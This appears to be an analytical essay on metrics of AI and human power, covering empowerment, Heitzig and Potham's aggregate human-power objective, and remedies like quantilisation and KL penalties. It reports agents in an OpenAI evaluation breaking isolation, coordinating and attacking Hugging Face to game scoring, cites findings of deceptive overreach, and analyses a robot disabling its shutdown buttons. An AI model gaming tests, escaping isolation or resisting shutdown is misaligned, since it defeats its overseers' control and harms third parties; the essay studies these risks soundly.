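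Social influence is especially hard to compare with anything else. AISI studies human influence alongside cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Evaluators can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but this does not measure how much an organisation has come to depend on a system's advice. Power that grows slowly is also hard to test. Each run of *SysAdmin* covered ten tasks of at most 25 turns, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that future tests last for days or weeks.

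One response is to judge the overall situation instead of relying on a single metric. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, does this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assesses whether AI agents inside a company have the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The assessment covers companies instead of individual models, so it can include each company's safeguards and the number of agents the company runs.

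A June report by METR (2026) found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also gave little weight to propensity benchmarks. METR's approach can account for kinds of power that have no unit, but it depends on the evaluators' judgement and on what companies show them, and it doesn't produce a number usable as a power penalty.

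### The joint power of many agents

Tests of single agents leave out the power that agents can gain by working together, which played a part in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on a large number of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored so that the agents could get a passing mark.

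METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own results at risk to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents.

Separate power scores for each agent would miss this, even if they were added together. Suppose ten agents can each learn one digit of a ten-digit code that opens a safe. Each agent scores 0 on a test of whether it can open the safe, so the scores add up to 0. If the agents can exchange messages, all ten can open it. A measure therefore has to cover the whole group and the ways its members can communicate. OpenAI's plan to isolate the agents would have made individual scores more informative, but only if the isolation had worked.

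The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI called METR's number of agents accurate. METR acknowledged that its data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and that there was so much data that its investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the report notes any omission that is important to its conclusions.

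OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Evaluations that cover only released models would have missed it, however well they measured power.

The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement from June, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain long-term power. It does show that agents can gain a great deal of power while pursuing a very limited goal. But no one had trained these agents to keep a power score low, and METR's account does not suggest that they worked together to avoid one. The incident is therefore an example of a kind of power that individual tests omit, but not an example of optimisation against a power metric driving such power to an extreme.

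## Human power as the objective of an AI system

Designers could reward an AI system for increasing people's power instead of penalising it for increasing its own. Such a system would have a reason to help people and to avoid taking control from them, even if nobody had listed the ways it might take it. But it may still sacrifice any kind of human power that its metric leaves out.

### Empowerment

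The first measure that researchers used for this purpose was empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They wanted to give artificial agents a motive that didn't depend on any particular task. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the greatest amount of information that a noisy connection can reliably carry. Here the connection is the world itself:

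empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions.

For example, a person with two buttons that light two different lamps has 1 bit of empowerment, and a person with eight such buttons and lamps has 3 bits. If each of the two buttons lights the wrong lamp 10 percent of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the lamps light at random, it falls to 0.

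An agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe that influence, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count toward empowerment. If the sensor covers where a person can go but not what they own, taking their property does not directly change their empowerment score.

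*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces the use of empowerment in assistants. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with rules that include keeping the human's empowerment high. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which is hard to compute, so later researchers trained assistants to increase approximations of it. Du and colleagues (2020) used the variety of final states a person could reach, and Myers and colleagues (2024) used learned representations of how a person's actions affect the future. Assistants trained this way don't have to guess what the person wants.

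However, empowerment also counts control that nobody wants. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can either let the person move towards the goals, or block those moves and activate a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals unblocked, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore activates the board, and the person can't reach any goal.

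Empowerment also stays the same if someone swaps a person's controls so that the "left" key moves them right, because each key still has a distinct effect. But the person may be unable to get where they want to go until they work out the new layout.

### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment has no built-in reason to protect anyone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 simulated worlds. Each was a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each planned a path to a goal square, earned a point for reaching it, and then got a new goal elsewhere. They trained assistants with two objectives, neither of which included the bystander. One rewarded the assistant for the user's empowerment, and the other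 for inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it.

The researchers estimated empowerment by how much information an agent's next action gave about its position three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 per row.

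| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. In one layout, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when it tried to move near the user.

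Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-based assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

These rates count any decrease in the bystander's power as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would seem to disempower it in about half of the layouts by chance. Only the 96 percent rate is far above that level, and the 27 and 31 percent rates are well below it. The researchers also generated layouts in which boxes hemmed in the user at the start, and they measured only the bystander's control over its own position. The experiments therefore show that assistants can disempower bystanders even when that is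 not their objective, but not how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the bystander's power would be an omitted attribute. By Theorem 1, it would fall to its lower bound if the assistant could always exchange it for more power for the user, but in these grids the assistant often couldn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way, which would explain the drop from 56 to 31 percent.

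Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective, with the same weight as the user's. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts of a different kind. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. They note that the mathematics does not determine how much weight each person should get, and that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

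### From possible goals to one person's power

Heitzig and Potham try to solve both problems by measuring people's ability to reach goals and including everyone in the total. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal, the robot uses a model of how the person would act if they had that goal to calculate their capability, C.

A person's capability for a goal is the discounted probability that they would reach it if they pursued it. Capability is 1 if the goal has already been reached and 0 if it cannot be reached. With a discount factor of 0.9, the capability for a goal that takes two steps and is reached 80 percent of the time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest of several formulas that their axioms for capability allow.

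A person's individual power combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliable outcomes. Each part of the formula follows from an axiom and the requirement that power rises continuously with every capability.

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | It makes no difference which goal has which capability | All goals have the same kind of term |
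| Independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher | The terms add up |
| Unreachable Goal Invariance | Adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing | Its term is 0 |
| Reliability Preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | ζ is above 1 |
| Delay Invariance | Discounting every capability equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher | Each term is a power of C |
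| Composition Additivity | A person's power in two unrelated settings adds up | The formula uses a logarithm |

The axioms don't fix the exact value of ζ. If a person can choose freely among *k* outcomes, their power is log₂ *k*. If the *k* outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, their power is (1 − ζ) × log₂ *k*. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which makes these two values equally far from zero.

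The next table uses this value and leaves out discounting.

| Situation | Sum of C² | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One certain outcome, no choice | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four outcomes in all | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One coin toss, no choice | 2 × ¼ = ½ | −1 bit | 0 bits |

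A person who chooses between two coin tosses has some influence, since each choice rules out two of the four outcomes. But their individual power is no higher than that of someone who has no choice and faces a certain outcome, because the uncertainty cancels the value of the choice.

In the switchboard example, individual power gives the right answer. It is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the robot unblocks the four goals, and it falls without limit if the robot activates the board, because every capability is then 0. Individual power and empowerment can also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 50,000 random one-step situations where every outcome counted as a goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on individual power was only 0.58.

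Individual power also avoids a fault in the version of POWER for a human and an AI system, where a person's score could stay high because the AI system shared their goals, even if it pursued them without accepting corrections. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't know the person's goal, so it can't make many conflicting goals attainable unless the person's actions determine which one is achieved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quantify this. If a person has two equally likely, mutually exclusive goals and a capability of 0.9 for each, the outcome must provide at least 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about which goal they were pursuing.

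### Adding up power across people and time

The next formula combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

Anonymity requires that it doesn't matter who has which amount of power. Disempowerment Focus requires that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Together with an independence axiom like the one for goals, these axioms lead to a sum in which people with little power count most. The exponential form follows from Delay Invariance and either Inequality Aversion or Limited Trade-Off. Inequality Aversion requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the total. Limited Trade-Off requires that some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A version of Composition Additivity for a single person gives the logarithm.

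The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of −log₂ (⅛ + ⅛) = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate is only −log₂ (1/64 + ½) = 0.96, even though their total is 7 bits instead of 6. The formula would also discourage an assistant from helping its user in ways that reduce a bystander's power. If both start with 3 bits and the assistant raises the user to 4 while lowering the bystander to 1, the aggregate falls from 2 to 0.83.

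Heitzig and Potham proposed ξ = 1 in 2025 because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. But this protection doesn't extend to larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, taking one person's last choice raises the aggregate as long as each of the others goes from 1 bit to more than 2. A general condition in the 2026 paper implies that ξ would have to be about 33 to rule out such a trade among 8 billion people with 1 bit each. The aggregate would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

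The formula also gives larger populations lower scores. The aggregate is 3 for one person with 3 bits, 2 for two such people, and 1 for four. If the system counted only people alive at the time, a birth would lower the score and a death could raise it. This can't happen in Heitzig and Potham's model because the set of people is fixed. However, they expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human when the method is applied on a very large scale.

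The last formula covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(sum of γ^t × 2^(−ηP) over future times)^ρ]

E is the average over possible futures, γ is the robot's discount factor, and *t* is the number of steps from now. Prefix Independence requires that adding the same first period to two futures doesn't change which one ranks higher. Impatience requires that power counts for more if it comes sooner. Together, they lead to ordinary discounting. A delay axiom then narrows the choice to three forms. One is unaffected by inequality between periods, one rewards it, and one penalises it. Heitzig and Potham chose the last by making η (eta) positive, and made a similar choice about uncertainty by making ρ (rho) positive.

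For example, suppose both parameters are 1 and there is no discounting. An aggregate of 2 in each of two periods gives L = 1, while 3 in one period and 1 in the other gives 0.68. Anyone who thinks people should be free to give up power now to have more later could accept all the axioms for time and still reject this choice.

### What a robot with this objective would do

In one of several simple situations that Heitzig and Potham analyse, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who doesn't always pick the right one. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. With individual power as the objective, the best number is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, that is 19 options.

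This is a more sensible answer, but the person would still pick the option they wanted only 53 percent of the time. With five options they would succeed 83 percent of the time, yet their measured power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. When ζ is 2, the metric can therefore be higher with more options even if the person picks the wrong one much more often.

The robot may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person can order A or B but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot acts on the first order, the capability for each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96, because most mistakes send the person back to the start instead of causing the wrong action. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit.

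In another case, the robot can commit in advance to a way of behaving. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a single fully rational person, the robot does best to commit to what it would have done anyway, because the person can plan better when they know how it will react. They also expect, with less formal support, that the robot will follow social norms and will divide resources evenly unless power grows very steeply with resources.

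The results for shutdown are less reassuring. A robot has a pause button and a destroy button that it can disable. It will usually disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It keeps the pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or the robot's help is too valuable.

Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. They find that the robot leaves the pause button enabled if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11. But their calculation uses *y*^(−ξη) for a person with *y* bits of power, while their definition of the metric gives 2^(−ξη*y*). With the second formula and ξ = η = 1, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and each further bit of help roughly halves it. A more useful robot therefore has a reason to disable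 the button at a lower chance of being paused.

The metric counts people's ability to pause the robot as one more choice between two options, worth 1 bit, and the robot weighs it against everything else it does for them. This is Neth's second kind of fault, in which a proxy includes the right feature but combines it with the others too simply.

Heitzig and Potham mention other possible problems. The robot might give people false beliefs about what others will do, if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might do research that only it can understand and so gain more power than the people it helps. It might also shift power between people or between time periods. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so increases aggregate human power as measured by the metric. This defence works only if the metric is right.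 If the metric leaves out the value of knowing the truth, a higher score is no reason to accept the deception.

### How much testing the proposal has had

The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment. A robot and a simulated person shared a small grid in which a locked door stood between the person and a green square. The person wanted to reach the square but couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know the person's goal, and its objective treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

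This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any information about the person's goal. But the experiment had only one person, so it could not test the rules for adding up power across people. The robot also had no pause button to disable and no way to deceive anyone. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are "crucially needed", and they call for independent researchers to look for ways to break the approach.

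Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, propose monitoring systems in use by comparing how often people get what they were pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. If the rates are 80 and 25 percent, for example, the interactions reveal at least 0.96 bits about people's goals. The number also depends on the list of goals and on accurate records of what people were trying to do. They warn against rewarding a system for the number, because that would corrupt the measurement, and they do not claim that individual power or empowerment would be a safe objective on its own.

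### Which goals count

Because of Neutrality, the result depends on how finely the designers divide up possible goals. Suppose a robot can let a person choose either between two budgets for their town or among 1,000 backgrounds for their phone. If the designers list one goal for each budget and one for each background, the first choice is worth 1 bit and the second almost 10 bits. Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same difficulty for POWER, and here it could lead a robot to replace important choices with trivial ones.

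Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that mistakes or manipulation in the list of possible goals could distort the metric. They suggest making every state of the world a possible goal as one alternative. This removes the need for a separate list, but the result still depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This would give less weight to goals about phone backgrounds, but the robot would need to form beliefs about people's actual goals, which the original proposal avoids.

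Some goals are also about how something happens. A person may want to live somewhere pleasant and also to choose the place themselves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the metric can include goals about a sequence of events if each state records its history. If the history doesn't record who chose the place, the person's goal of choosing it can't add to their measured power.

### Errors in the model of human behaviour

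The robot calculates capabilities from its own model of how people act, so an error in the model can look like an increase in human power. In the menu example, suppose the robot's model sets β to 5 when it is really 3. The robot will offer about 147 options and calculate that the person has 5.2 bits of power. In reality, the person will find the right option only 12 percent of the time and have 1.1 bits, less than half what they would have with 19 options.

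Heitzig and Potham use the term "wishful thinking" for the danger that an AI system's models are convenient but wrong. Choices about training, the level of detail in the world model and the list of goals could all produce such models. A robot that can influence its own model has an incentive to make people seem more capable than they are. Even without that incentive, optimisation tends to select the actions whose benefits the model overstates most.

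### Power that people have only together

Heitzig and Potham did not study people's ability to affect each other's power. Their main metric adds up individuals' power, so it can miss power that a group has only when its members act together.

An election shows how serious this omission can be. Suppose 101 people vote on whether to adopt plan A or plan B, and those are the only two goals. The metric averages over the goals that other people might have, so for each voter the other 100 votes are like coin tosses. Each voter therefore has a probability of about 0.54 of getting the plan they vote for. With ζ = 2, each voter's power is log₂ (2 × 0.54²), or about −0.8 bits. If the robot cancels the vote and always adopts plan A, everyone's measured power rises to 0 bits.

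With an odd number of voters, the election scores higher than a fixed result only if there are one or three voters. Reliability Preference requires ζ to be above 1, and for any such ζ the fixed result scores higher once the electorate is large enough. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss elections, but they mention that one could also measure the collective power of any group. All 101 voters acting together can guarantee either plan, so the group has 1 bit of power with the vote and 0 without it. A metric that included groups could therefore protect the election, but someone would have to decide which of the enormous number of possible groups to count and how much weight to give each.

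### Dependence and wellbeing

The metric also counts power that people have only because of the robot. If someone who can cook comes to rely entirely on a robot for meals, their measured power may rise even as they lose the skill. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that, at some small rate, it might break down or start working against people. This would give it a reason to keep people capable without it, but the strength of that reason would depend on the rate the designers chose.

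Wellbeing matters to people apart from power, but there is reason to expect the two to go together. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. It also cites Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people's mental health can suffer when their actions make no difference.

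But these findings concern people with little control and don't show that more options always make life better. Heitzig and Potham's metric includes freedom from pain only as one possible goal among many, and only as something a person is able to attain. Two people with the same capabilities have the same score even if only one of them is lonely.

People may also be better off for giving up options, as they often do when they marry, have children or settle in one place. An irreversible choice can lower a person's measured power, so the robot may have a reason to delay it. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, because a person who could never make such a choice would also lack the power to attain the goal behind it.

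## Remedies when some kinds of power cannot be measured

Heitzig and Potham expect their metric of human power to miss something important, and metrics of AI power have similar gaps. Designers who accept this can still try to limit the damage by keeping the omitted kinds of power from changing, revising the metric over time, optimising it less, or combining it with other metrics. Neth discusses several such remedies for proxies in general and finds serious problems with all of them.

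Neth also argues that designers can't avoid the problem of choosing a metric by requiring only that a system's preferences be consistent. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised some utility function. One axiom is that an agent that prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. A designer could therefore require the system to satisfy the axioms without writing down a function. But the axioms don't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers, so a system that satisfies them could still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences as well is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

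### Holding the omitted attributes constant

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the system to keep every attribute its proxy omits at its starting value, so that it cannot take resources away from those attributes. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. It therefore equals true utility in every state the system can visit (Proposition 2), and any increase in the proxy is also an increase in true utility.

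The gain may be small, however. The recommendation service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which already uses all of its resources, so a system that has to leave diversity and well-being unchanged can't raise true utility above its initial 16. If the proxy counts revenue and diversity instead, the system can move resources from diversity to revenue until it has 5 units of each, which raises true utility to 18.

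The remedy helps more in the open-ended task, where a penalty on money led an AI system to take 100 units of influence. Suppose the system starts with no power, must keep its influence at 0, and has a proxy equal to output minus the harm done by its money. It then takes ten units of money, and true utility is 5. This is half the best possible value, but far better than the −400 under the partial penalty.

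But a designer who could detect changes in the system's influence could add influence to the metric and wouldn't need this remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact measures such as attainable utility preservation are indirect attempts to do this, but they also have gaps.

When designers can't measure a kind of power, they can sometimes hold it roughly constant by removing the system's means of gaining it. For example, a system that communicates only with a small team can't directly influence anyone else. This restriction is practical for some research and engineering work, but it rules out most public uses of language models.

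### Revising the metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people intervene at regular intervals. Each time, they see how the world has changed and can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the system off.

This doesn't help in the worst case, because between two reviews the system could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. By Proposition 3, the best guaranteed result is therefore no gain, which people get by switching the system off immediately.

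To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it never moves to a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy score, keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting value, and keeps at least one attribute closer. For example, an efficient system that raised revenue and quality from 1 to 1.1 would lower diversity and well-being only from 7 to about 6.98.

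Under this assumption, Theorem 3 shows that the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those that add the most true utility per unit of the resource. Any efficient increase in the proxy then also increases true utility, as long as the system stays close enough to its starting state.

At the start of the recommendation example, a proxy that can include only two attributes should count revenue and quality, because their sensitivity is 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for the other two. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should drop the proxy to keep true utility at its peak.

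Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to a series of reviews, provided the system can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review. To see why speed matters, suppose the system in the open-ended task holds no money and gains one unit of influence a day. True utility peaks at 5 on day 10. With weekly reviews, people could stop the system on day 14, when true utility is 4.2. With monthly reviews, they would first look on day 30, when it is −15. If the system gained ten units a day, true utility would already be −175 at the first weekly review.

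The process can also get stuck. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue, quality and diversity and about 9.85 units of well-being. Three attributes are tied for the highest sensitivity, so we can't use Theorem 3 to choose a proxy with only two attributes, even though true utility is only 12.8.

Proposition 5 solves this by combining both remedies. At each review, the designers choose a proxy that includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others constant. The table shows what happens if the system finishes optimising each proxy before the next review.

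| Proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.8 |
| Revenue and well-being | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Quality and well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Diversity and revenue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state. They assume compactness, a concave true utility function and a convex constraint. The last two assumptions roughly mean that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the one before and uses no less of the available resources.

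Neth replies that designers needed a proxy because they could not make the measurements this process requires. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so designers must be able to measure all of them. They also need to know the sensitivities, which depend on true utility. The system must also hold the remaining attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure them.

This objection is strongest against Proposition 5. Theorem 3 is less demanding, because designers only need to know which attributes matter most, not their exact sensitivities. Some measurements are also too slow or expensive for training but good enough for an occasional review. For example, a yearly survey of how far staff rely on a system's advice could show that designers should add influence to the metric. Neth accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm. This also has some practical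 support. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on AI research agents, cites earlier work in which repeated rounds of human feedback reduced overoptimisation, although each round helped less than the one before.

### Stopping early

Neth considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they can think of, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, so they don't have to measure it.

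Even that can be difficult, because the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and a natural disaster or a hostile actor may be the real cause of a decline. True utility may also fall from the start, in which case stopping limits the loss but brings no gain. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions may keep a policy going after people notice that it has failed.

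Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a stopping rule that doesn't require observing the true reward during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Each reward function points in a direction in the space of possible policies. If the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, they rank all policies in the same order. The larger the angle between them, the more their rankings can differ.

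Training first moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. When the policy reaches a limit of what the environment allows, it has to turn and move along that limit. Each turn takes it further from the original direction, so it gains less proxy reward for the same amount of change. Eventually, moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

Designers may know that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ. In that case, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, this threshold is half the highest rate. Until the rate falls below the threshold, no true reward within θ of the proxy can decrease.

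Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments without the rule. It never fell when the agents used the rule, but they lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential. The rule may offer no protection if the designers underestimate the angle.

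A metric that omits many kinds of power may require training to stop very early. As a rough illustration, suppose five kinds matter equally and are at right angles to each other in this space. A metric that counts four of them is about 27 degrees from the true reward, so training should stop when the rate of gain falls below 45 percent of its maximum. A metric that counts only one is about 63 degrees away, so training should stop when the rate falls below 89 percent of its maximum. But designers who don't know how many kinds of power they have omitted can't calculate the angle.

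### Choosing at random among good options

Another way to optimise less is to choose one of the better options at random instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a version of this called quantilisation. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

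A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as records of how people have done the task. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can then be more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 plans in the trusted distribution would give the system a dangerous kind of power that the metric omits. If *q* is 0.1, the system picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the omitted kind of power is and all the dangerous plans have top scores. In that case, a system that always took the highest-scoring plan would pick a dangerous one every time.

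*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilisation gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value and the system chooses only from trusted actions. If hidden harms reduce true value by an average of 0.2 points in the trusted distribution and there are no hidden benefits, they reduce the true value of the system's actions by at most 2 points on average when *q* is 0.1. If the proxy can also underestimate by any amount, quantilisation has no guarantee, and imitating the trusted behaviour is safer.

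Carey tested quantilisation in three simple games with misleading proxies. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forward received a reward for leaning forward, and the agent that optimised this reward fell over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisers in all three games. But only one quantiliser did substantially better than plain imitation, in the hopping game, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The experiments are therefore good evidence against full optimisation but weak evidence that quantilisation is better than imitation.

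Another problem, raised in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is where to get the trusted distribution. If most of its high-scoring plans involve gaining power, a plan chosen at random from them usually will too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation among the decision rules it analyses, so its arguments about power-seeking can still apply to a system that chooses at random.

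The upper limit on risk also rises quickly with repetition. If a system picks each of ten steps from the top 10 percent, the whole sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Developers face the same problem if they treat each quantiliser's behaviour as the trusted distribution for the next one. After three rounds, a plan that began with a chance of 1 in 10,000 could have a chance of 1 in 10. It is also unclear how to build a quantiliser in practice. One participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter called training one an open problem.

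### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can instead let a system optimise but penalise it for departing from a trusted policy. They already do this when they train language models on human feedback, usually with a penalty based on the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when such a penalty can work. They call a proxy correlated if its reward tends to rise and fall with true reward in the situations that a trusted policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speeds normally accompany shorter journey times. But when self-driving cars optimised average speed, they blocked the slip roads onto a motorway, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not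 reveal the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove the following bound for any policy that stays within the situations and actions the trusted policy can reach:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is r. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they encounter and the actions they take. It rises steeply when the new policy often does things that the trusted policy rarely does.

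For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen. The bound therefore shows how much proxy gain is needed to justify a given departure from trusted behaviour, but not whether a safe improvement exists.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better. The usual penalty compares only the actions the policies choose in a given situation. The χ² penalty in the table also compares the situations they reach, except for the language model, where the two comparisons are equivalent.

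| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

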